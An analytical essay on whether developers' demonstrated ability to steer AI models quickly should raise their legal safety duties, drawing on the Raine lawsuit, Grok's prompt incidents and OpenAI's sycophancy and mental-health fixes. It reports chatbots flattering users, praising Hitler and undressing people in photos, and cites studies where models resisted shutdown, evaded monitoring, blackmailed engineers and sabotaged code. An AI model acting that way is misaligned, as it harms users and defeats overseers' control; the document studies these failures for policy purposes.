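# Should proof that developers can steer AI models raise their legal safety duties?

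## The argument from quick fixes to stricter duties

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued the company that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* compares how ChatGPT handles two kinds of request. ChatGPT refuses to provide the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, because the book is under copyright. When their son wrote about suicide, they allege, ChatGPT continued the conversation, although OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The parents attribute the difference to OpenAI's written rules for the model, which listed copyrighted material as content to refuse but, for suicide, only instructed the model to "take extra care". OpenAI disputes their account and told the court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100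 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Developers, meaning the companies that train AI models or control the versions the public uses, have several times changed a model's behavior within days, usually after an outcry. Many safety laws require a company to do only what is feasible. If developers can do more than they have admitted, these laws could perhaps require more of them.

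### Where a developer can change behaviour

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into a likely continuation. The developer sets the weights in training, then adds other software around the finished model. The developer can change the model's behaviour at five points in this process. Companies publish few figures on what each kind of change costs, so any ranking by cost is rough.

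The slowest and most expensive way to steer a model is to change its training data, the text and images from which it learns. Developers select and clean this material. For example, OpenAI used image-recognition software to remove pornography from the data for its image generator DALL-E, as Salvaggio (2026) recalls in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*. New data affects the public only after new training, which takes weeks or months for a large model. In Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury called this method "fairly expensive".

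Post-training comes after the main training run and shapes how a model answers and what it refuses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, "reward signals" score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in about a year to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. Each update costs far less than training a new model, but the signals interact. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, and the resulting model flattered its users.

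The system prompt is quicker to change. It consists of standing instructions that the developer places before every user's message. Because these are ordinary text, an employee can rewrite them in minutes at almost no cost. OpenAI sent out new instructions late on a Sunday night to curb the flattery. But a system prompt controls a model only loosely. Salvaggio calls such prompts "imperfect constraints that are easily broken", and Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, made a similar point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025): "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts."

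Filters are separate programs that check a user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user does. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its filters automatically block answers that go against the model's safety training. Some services also rewrite a user's request without showing the user, which Salvaggio calls "shadow prompting". A developer can very quickly change the threshold at which an existing filter acts. Building a new filter takes longer because it needs examples and testing, and every filter adds some computing to each message and blocks some harmless ones. Filters also miss some harmful content. OpenAI conceded that its own had sometimes underestimated the severity of what they were checking, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

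The last group is product features, such as memory of earlier conversations, break reminders, parental controls and limits on who may use each tool. Switching off or restricting a feature can take as little as a day, and the main drawback is that people lose the use of it. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers after users had made the chatbot undress women in photographs. Ashley St Clair, one of the women targeted, told Fortune (2026) that the restriction was "not effective at all" because many of the accounts that targeted her already belonged to verified users.

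A developer can also undo a change in all these places at once by replacing the model with an earlier version. OpenAI did this in about 24 hours in April 2025. This works only if an earlier version lacks the fault.

A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, that makes a harmful output less likely. Safeguards rely on a broader property, steerability, which is how far, how reliably and how quickly a developer can change a model's behaviour in an intended direction. To measure it, Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave models 76 scenarios that invite an AI system to resist shutdown, evade monitoring or copy itself, and added a short text to each prompt. One mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, showed such conduct in 81.69% of its answers when the text encouraged it and in 2.82% when the text forbade it. The gap of almost 79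 points shows how far a few sentences can push the model, but he did not report a run without either text, so the result does not show how much the prohibition improved on the model's ordinary behaviour.

Hoscilowicz also distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to get behaviour the developer has ruled out. The two tend to increase together because the same techniques serve both.

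### What a safety duty is

A legal safety duty requires people or companies to protect others from harm, and those who breach it can face a penalty or have to pay for the damage. Regulators enforce some of these duties. A legislature or agency writes the rule, and officials can then demand documents, order changes or impose fines without waiting for a victim to sue. The Independent reported that during the Grok affair, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted xAI and X, the platform where Grok was posting its images, and began what it called an "expedited assessment" of their response.

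Other duties depend on lawsuits, in which a judge or jury decides after the harm whether the defendant fell short. The Raines are suing OpenAI for negligence and under strict product liability. Negligence depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, while strict product liability depends on whether its product was defective, however careful the company was. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) summarises a common test for defective design, under which the plaintiff must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, meaning one that was safer, practical and affordable. The Raines also argue, as California allows, that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

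The effect of proof that developers can steer their models depends on who enforces the duty. A regulator can use the proof to set a requirement for a whole industry, with a compliance date. A court applies it to one product and one injury, and other companies may then adjust because they fear being sued next.

Many duties of both sorts stop at what is feasible. A feasibility standard is a legal rule that requires as much protection as can be achieved, and no more. The reasons for stopping there are practical. A penalty for failing to do the impossible prevents no harm unless it drives the company out of the activity altogether, and legislators who wanted that would have passed a ban. The standard also spares them from naming a technique that may be out of date in two years, because the level of protection rises as methods improve. (Statutes and courts differ on whether "feasible" takes in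 cost as well as engineering.)

The arrangement has a well-known weakness. What the law requires depends on what can be done, but the regulated company usually knows most about that and has a strong incentive to understate it. Much of the appeal of the argument from quick fixes is that a hurried public fix is evidence of what can be done that doesn't depend on the company's estimate.

### The four premises

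Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Developers have changed deployed models' behaviour quickly and cheaply.
2. What they did for those behaviours they could do for the behaviours that safety duties concern.
3. The law should require what is feasible.
4. Raising the duty would not destroy the ability or the openness on which it relies.

Therefore the duty should rise.

Premise 1 is a claim about past events, and the record of incidents can confirm or refute it. Premise 2 generalises from matters developers have adjusted quickly, such as flattery, copyright and political slant, to those that safety duties concern, such as encouragement of self-harm, sexual images of real people and help with weapons. The Raines' complaint makes this step when it moves from song lyrics and book texts to suicide. If both premises hold, stronger safeguards are feasible.

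The argument reaches a conclusion about the law only at premise 3, which moves from what developers can do to what they must do. How that step works depends on the law already in place. Where a feasibility standard applies, a court or regulator may find that more is achievable than it had supposed, and the standard then requires more without anyone rewriting it. Where the law requires only that a developer publish a safety plan, for example, a legislature would first have to create the stronger duty. The argument also doesn't establish how much the duty should rise, so someone could accept every premise and still think it should rise only a little.

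Premise 4 is a reply to the worry that a stricter duty would defeat itself. Outsiders know about quick fixes largely because developers describe them, and a developer that expects every such account to raise its legal burden may publish less. OpenAI, for example, published a detailed account of the flattery episode, and xAI made Grok's system prompt public after the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025.

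The stricter duty could also reduce the ability to steer models, or at least limit it to models whose weights are kept private. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain to remove the refusals. Hoscilowicz observes that withholding the weights is the only widely used way to keep a model steerable for its developer while making it less steerable for attackers. A duty to keep firm control of a model might therefore count against open release. Those who hold premise 4 can concede these drawbacks, but they have to maintain that enough ability and openness would remain for the stricter duty to work.

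### Who presses the argument and who resists it

Plaintiffs make this argument in its plainest form. The Raines plead that safer alternatives "were both feasible and obvious": OpenAI's guidelines had required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright from 2022 until May 2024, and the company still used hard refusals for copyright. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists their suit with others over ChatGPT. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge approved joint leadership for the plaintiffs in the coordinated litigation. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October.

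Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and critic of AI, makes the most developed version of this argument outside the courts. He was answering X, whose safety team had responded to the Grok images by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On that view, the model is a neutral tool and the user is responsible for its output. Salvaggio replies that this accounts for the influence of the training data and the user's prompt but leaves out everything the company does in between. He grants that a company has limited control over the response to any single prompt, but argues that it has "enormous leverage" over the range of possible outputs and that using this leverage is most of what the industry does.

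His best example is Grok's filter, which already detected sexual images and hid them behind a warning that users had to click through. The same detector could have kept them off the public feed. Since xAI had the tool and chose the milder setting, Salvaggio counts publishing the images as an editorial decision and holds Musk and his team responsible for it. His conclusion is about blame, and he does not propose a level for any legal duty. But his remark that the system "could easily refuse to harass women" is the claim about feasibility that premises 1 and 2 depend on.

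Others have made the point more briefly. In *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact urges companies to accept that "whatever a bot is saying is a result of its human guidance". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is less accusatory but would point regulators to much the same places, including training data, memory and default prompts. The British prime minister's spokesperson thought that restricting Grok's image tool to subscribers was insulting to victims, but said it proved that "X can move swiftly when it wants to do so".

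Developers resist stricter duties, but they seldom deny that they can steer their models. OpenAI's reported defence in the Raine case concerns causation, and in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) the company added that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. It also gives a different history of the disputed safeguard. The Raines describe a flat refusal, while OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. In another suit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

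When developers do cite technical limits, they say that their safeguards are unreliable. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations, so a chatbot that correctly refers a user to a hotline at first might later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI has since worked on the problem, and in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) it announced updates for detecting risk that emerges over time.

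Some researchers go further and take the quick fixes as evidence that developers control their models poorly. xAI needed 16 hours to end the July 2025 episode in which Grok praised Hitler. *If we can’t control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?*, published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice with an emphasis on AI risk, treats this as luck because the company managed it only by going back to an earlier version. Experimental evidence also supports caution. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering worked less well the more exactly the researchers specified the behaviour they wanted, although it tested only single exchanges and left out safety-critical subjects.

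People who doubt that developers can control AI models do not always oppose stricter law. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, told Canadian parliamentarians after the Grok scandal that "not even their own creators fully know how to understand" such systems or how to control them, according to the record at openparliament.ca. In the same answer, he said existing legislation should deal with the present harms by applying liability.

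## How quickly developers have changed model behaviour

Premise 1 is that developers have changed deployed models' behaviour quickly and cheaply. Many quick changes are on public record, but they differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is undoing, where the developer removes its own recent change. Instructing means adding text to the system prompt and relying on the model to follow it. Building a new safeguard takes the most work, because someone has to define the harmful answers, collect examples, train the model or program a filter, and test the result. Most safety duties require building, so a quick change supports the argument from quick fixes only to the extent that it resembles building.

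### Undoing a recent change

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction in its public system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed a recent recruit who had edited the prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin said the company reverted the edit "immediately" once people pointed it out. When Fortune then asked Grok about Musk, it answered that he does amplify disinformation. This was only one check, but the instruction had blocked that kind of answer.

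A similar edit did more damage three months later. By xAI's account, someone altered the prompt of Grok's reply account on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or cuts to Medicaid. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. In its eventual statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, xAI admitted that the edit had bypassed its review process. Besides publishing its prompts, the company promised to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

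These measures did not prevent a worse failure eight weeks later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model added a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. Staff noticed the posts the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot on X 16 hours after the update went live. Staff looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system and observing what changed, and blamed three of the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines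 together had led Grok to repeat the extremist views of the users it was replying to. The company deleted the old code and reorganised the system.

PolitiFact notes that xAI had also edited its published prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Some press reports trace the antisemitic posts to that edit, which casts some doubt on this account. Either way, a few sentences of text were enough to produce the behaviour. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so a regulator who relied on that history would have missed the instruction that the company itself blamed.

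In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within about five days of launching it. The company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, then spent two days watching how people used it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

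OpenAI gave no figure for how much the new instructions or the older model reduced the flattery. The reversal also meant losing the withdrawn update's work on memory and fresher data.

OpenAI's explanation of why it needed the reversal is less favourable to premise 1. Its automated tests before the launch gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and chose to trust the users' reactions. A developer may therefore be able to remove a fault within a day or two of deciding to, but still be unable to notice it before release. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let personality faults block a launch.

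### Adding an instruction

The New York Times measured how far instructions alone had moved Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the connection that outside software uses to reach a model. They recreated the chatbot's earlier behaviour by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. By 11 July 2025, according to the passage of the Times article that FlowingData (2025) quotes, xAI's updates had pushed the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

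Some of Grok's answers changed within weeks or days. The 16 May version gave no answer on whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". On 6 July, after xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", its answer was the left. Its answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first repair after the Hitler posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that a further change undid this within days.

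The Times test is the closest thing in these incidents to a controlled experiment, because the questions stayed the same while the instructions varied. A version of Grok that xAI offered to businesses without its editorial instructions also gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is further evidence that the slant came from the prompt. The test therefore supports the claim that a developer can alter a model's behaviour in days at trivial cost.

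The test gives less support to the claim that developers can control their models. Steering a model means moving it in the intended direction, and Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke". If he wanted it to move right on every question, about a third of the answers went the wrong way. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, as telling the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and still criticises Musk every day.

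Changing a model's answer to one question is easier than changing how it responds to people in distress. WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his concerns. The developer knew the exact question and could easily see whether the fix had worked. People in distress phrase things in many different ways, and often the danger is clear only from what they said much earlier.

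In a fourth case that July, xAI had to correct behaviour it had not asked for. Users found that its new model, Grok 4, searched for Musk's posts before answering some contentious questions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up what Musk had written about the war. The news agency AFP ran its own test and found that Grok did this for certain questions but not for most, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison's explanation was that the model had information linking it to xAI, and xAI to Musk, and used his opinions as a guide for its answers.

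The story broke on 11 July. Two days later xAI added a note to the prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", and on 15 July it added instructions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The main one told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to search the web for facts about its own identity, since a search for its surname had led it to the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) records that xAI later added "even when asked" to this second instruction, presumably because the first wording had left a gap. xAI introduced the instructions within four days of the story breaking, but by its own account they were a stopgap for a fault in the model.

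Other developers patch their models this way. According to a review cited by Platformer, the system prompt for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, ran to 17,000 words and contained many "hotfixes", short passages added to correct problems found after release. Anthropic used one to tell the model that Donald Trump was president, because its training data ended before the 2024 election. More exact methods exist but need more preparation. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge, by finding the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplifying them. Discussing the "white genocide" episode, two computer scientists said that editing the system prompt is how one would change a chatbot's output extremely fast, with no regard for the effect on the rest of the system.

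### Building a safeguard for people in distress

OpenAI's work on mental-health conversations in 2025 comes much closer to what a safety duty would require. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company first defined the kinds of harm and wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal responses, rated the models' answers or gave advice. OpenAI then trained the model further and put the new version into ChatGPT on 3 October. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI also began testing a separate safeguard in late September. When a conversation turns emotional, ChatGPT can pass a single message to another model that handles such subjects with more care.

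OpenAI estimated from real use that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. It also ran automated tests and asked clinicians to compare answers.

| Subject of the conversation | Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use | Share of acceptable answers in automated tests, August to October version | Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
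|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

All three measures point the same way, but each has a weakness. The relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it warns that small differences in how it detects such conversations can change the results considerably. The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and other AI models graded the answers. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The old version was therefore bound to score poorly, and part of the rise from 27% to 92% may reflect the choice of questions.

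The clinicians' ratings depend less on software, and they show the smallest improvement even though the comparison was with an older model. Clinicians also disagreed about what a good answer was, with their judgments matching in 71% to 77% of cases. A court or regulator looking for a single estimate would do better to start from the clinicians' range of 39% to 52% than from the headline figure, though OpenAI organised these ratings too.

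The update had small side effects. The share of acceptable answers on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. Most other safety scores improved. On a hard set of requests for self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable answers rose from 80.5% to 89%.

The October version came seven weeks after the August one, and the clinicians had been contributing for several months. The work was still incomplete in October, when OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. In May 2026 it announced further training for cases where the danger emerges gradually. It reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by another 50% in its own tests, but did not give the underlying rates. It also introduced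 "safety summaries", short notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation to the next, so that a request that looks harmless on its own keeps its context. OpenAI had cautioned in October that its later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, so the two improvements cannot simply be added together.

### Restricting Grok's image tool

xAI dealt with the undressing scandal mainly by limiting access. In late 2025 and early January 2026, users flooded X with requests such as "hey @grok put her in a bikini", as WBUR (2026) reported, and Grok complied, including with photographs of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images that it generated and X spread at 23,000 or more. X followed its warning to users with the limit to paying subscribers, and it also blocked certain prompts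 in some countries.

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* explains why blocking by country could not solve the problem. Users can evade the block with a VPN, which disguises their location. Someone in a country without the block can also digitally undress a woman in Britain, and the picture can circulate in Britain within minutes. The article recommends applying the limits to users worldwide.

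There is little evidence on how well the restrictions worked. St Clair's complaint that many of her abusers already had verified accounts is credible but concerns one victim. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WIRED found Grok still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, months after xAI had promised to tighten its controls, and that xAI removed the links the reporters had found. This shows that xAI had not cleared the material from its platform, but not how often Grok still granted new requests. Measuring that would require sending the same prompts before and after each restriction and counting the refusals.

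Vergnolle's account suggests that xAI had few means of restricting Grok. She cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the dangers of their services. In one report, it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". In her view, Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". If she is right, xAI chose not to make a serious effort to restrict Grok, so its hurried restrictions are weak evidence of how well such an effort would have worked or how long it would have taken.

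Regulators have moved much more slowly than the company. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026, with a possible fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes, and in October Ofcom (2026) issued an update on the Grok investigation. French prosecutors have opened an inquiry. The European Commission was still investigating X on 3 December, eleven months after the scandal, although an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week.

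### What the incidents establish

| Date | Behaviour | What the developer changed | Time taken | Measured effect | What went wrong or remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump | Undoing: deleted a line of the system prompt | "Immediately" after users noticed, by xAI's account | One check by Fortune | A single employee could edit the prompt |
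| April 2025 | GPT-4o flattered users | Instructing, then undoing: new system prompt, then the earlier model | Prompt changed on the third day after launch; rollback about 24 hours | No figure | Tests before launch missed the fault |
| May 2025 | Grok raised "white genocide" unprompted | Undoing: reversed a system prompt edit | Several hours | No figure | The edit had bypassed review |
| May to July 2025 | Grok's political answers | Instructing: repeated system prompt edits | Days for some answers | More than half of 41 answers moved right, about a third left | Shifts in both directions, then reversals |
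| 7–8 July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler | Undoing: removed old instructions | Offline after 16 hours | No figure | Published prompts did not show the faulty line |
| 11–15 July 2025 | Grok 4 looked up Musk's views | Instructing: new system prompt lines | Four days | No figure | The model itself still needed a fix |
| August to October 2025 | ChatGPT's answers to people in distress | Building: new post-training and routing to other models | Seven weeks between versions, after months of preparation | 65–80% fewer undesired answers by OpenAI's estimate; 39–52% by clinicians' ratings | Risk that builds up slowly; slightly more factual errors |
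| January 2026 | Grok undressed people in photographs | Limits on a product feature, by subscription and country | Weeks | No figure | Paying users and VPNs; WIRED still found deepfakes in June |

Premise 1 is true of conspicuous behaviour. In six of the eight cases, the developer made a change within hours or days, usually after users, journalists or the company's owner had complained in public. Developers mostly did this by editing text, which requires almost no resources. A developer that says it needs months to remove a faulty instruction or restore last week's model will have trouble explaining why these changes took only hours or days.

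In four of those six cases, however, the developer was undoing its own recent mistake. These cases are good evidence that a company can review changes to prompts, watch for trouble after an update and keep an earlier version ready. But they are little evidence that it can remove a harm its models have always been prone to, because it would have no sound version to restore. The added instructions are slightly better evidence of that, since xAI used them to counter a habit that Grok 4 had picked up without being told to. But xAI published no test of how often the instructions worked, and research on the reliability of steering suggests that one is needed.

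The October update is the only case in which a developer built a safeguard against a serious and long-standing danger and published figures for the result. It took months and a large group of specialists, and it probably reduced bad answers by about half. That is a substantial gain, and a law could reasonably require such work, but it would be a mistake to base the deadline on how quickly Grok was repaired.

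The record is also a biased sample. Anyone on X could see whether Grok was still talking about South Africa, which gave xAI a strong reason to act and let outsiders check that it had. Conversations about suicide are private, so only the company can count how often its model handles them badly. When a fix fails where outsiders can't see it, the failure is unlikely to reach the public record, which makes developers' control look better than it is.

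## Whether control of one behaviour shows control of others

Premise 2 is that developers could also fix the behaviours that safety duties concern, as they did with flattery or political slant. Without this premise, the record of quick fixes proves only that developers could make those particular fixes.

A developer may visibly change a model's behaviour and still fall short of what a safety duty requires. Most checks measure a model's average behaviour, but harm often comes from rare cases. They rely on cooperative users, though some people will work hard to get round a safeguard. They use short exchanges because long ones are slow to test. They also look only at the behaviour the developer meant to change, so side effects elsewhere go unnoticed. A developer can narrow each of these gaps, but narrowing one is little evidence of having narrowed the others.

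### How steering works and how often it succeeds

Steering a model by prompt does not change its weights, and it works mainly because post-training has made the model likely to follow instructions. When Hoscilowicz used a short prompt to prohibit resisting shutdown, evading monitoring and similar conduct, such conduct appeared in 2.82% of answers from Qwen3-30B Instruct and 25.35% of answers from the base version, which had not gone through this post-training.

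Even models with post-training differ widely in how far they follow a system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with system prompts that contradicted the user. For example, the system prompt might ask for an answer in JSON, a data format, while the user asked for plain prose. Every model followed such instructions more than 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with them. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, the share of cases in which the model followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model. The tests covered only instructions that software can check, such as those on format, wording and style, and the paper leaves open whether the results would be the same for safety-critical conflicts. But most of the quick fixes to Grok were system prompt edits, and this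 range suggests that the same edit could work well on one company's model and hardly at all on another's.

Post-training changes a model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on testing the model, describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than post-training. After the flattery episode of April 2025, OpenAI scored its models' answers for flattery and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. In early tests on real traffic, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This slower repair is much better evidence of control than the hurried rollback, because OpenAI measured its effect in actual use.

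Premise 2 depends more on whether training against one fault improves conduct in situations the training did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with a test made up of fictional dilemmas, in which models had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training older Claude models directly on similar cases improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

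This experiment partly supports premise 2, because training on one subject improved conduct on a very different one. But a company under public pressure will probably train on the failure that made the news, and in the experiment that approach raised the test score without improving the audits.

Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between main training and alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. In the added stage, models trained on synthetic documents discussing their specification, the developer's written account of how they should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. A fix that works for one developer may therefore fail for another whose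 model has a different training history.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result with a similar method. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad AI behaviour. OpenAI presents these as early results and thinks other versions of the method might generalize better.

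A year after the blackmail findings, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The cases included sabotaging code and assisting fraud. They show that the work on blackmail did not settle how the models would behave in other high-stakes settings, though they do not show that it failed.

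### Steering from inside the model

A third method alters the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Researchers collect the activations for texts that express a concept and for texts that do not, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v. While the model writes, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. None of the fixes to Grok or ChatGPT described above is known to have used this method, so studies of it are only indirect evidence of what those companies can do. They are still useful because they test many behaviours under the same conditions.

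In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three small models towards 150 concepts, ranging from emoji use to the persona of a caring peer. They tested each concept on 50 prompts, using two ways of computing the steering direction and many strengths. Another AI model labelled each of the 1.4 million outputs as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer made sense, or successful if the answer was coherent and expressed the concept.

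Steering succeeded in 11% to 23% of outputs, depending on the model and method. These averages include steering strengths that were far too low or too high, so an engineer who tuned the strength for each case would do better. But the right strength varied greatly between concepts, and for some concepts a small increase took the output from unaffected to incoherent. Simple formatting and punctuation habits were also harder to induce (7% to 15%) than conversational behaviours such as asking a clarifying question (13% to 30%). How simple a behaviour looks is therefore a poor guide to how easily a developer can steer a model towards it, and premise 2 often relies on such impressions.

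Fan and colleagues also trained a program to predict the outcome from the model's activations over the first few words of an answer. On concepts that were not in its training data, the program had a macro-F1 score of about 0.7. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the program's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall (R) is the share of actual cases that it identified. A perfect predictor would score 1, and one that always predicted the same outcome would score at most a third. The program was worst at recognising success, and classified 20% to 37% of successful outputs as under-steered. The outcome of steering is therefore partly predictable, but not reliably enough for a developer to skip testing each new behaviour.

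*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) identifies a likely part of the explanation. Across six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, steering worked better where the activations for the wanted and unwanted answers were further apart relative to their scatter. The correlation was 0.76, so this measure accounts for about 58% of the variation in how well steering worked.

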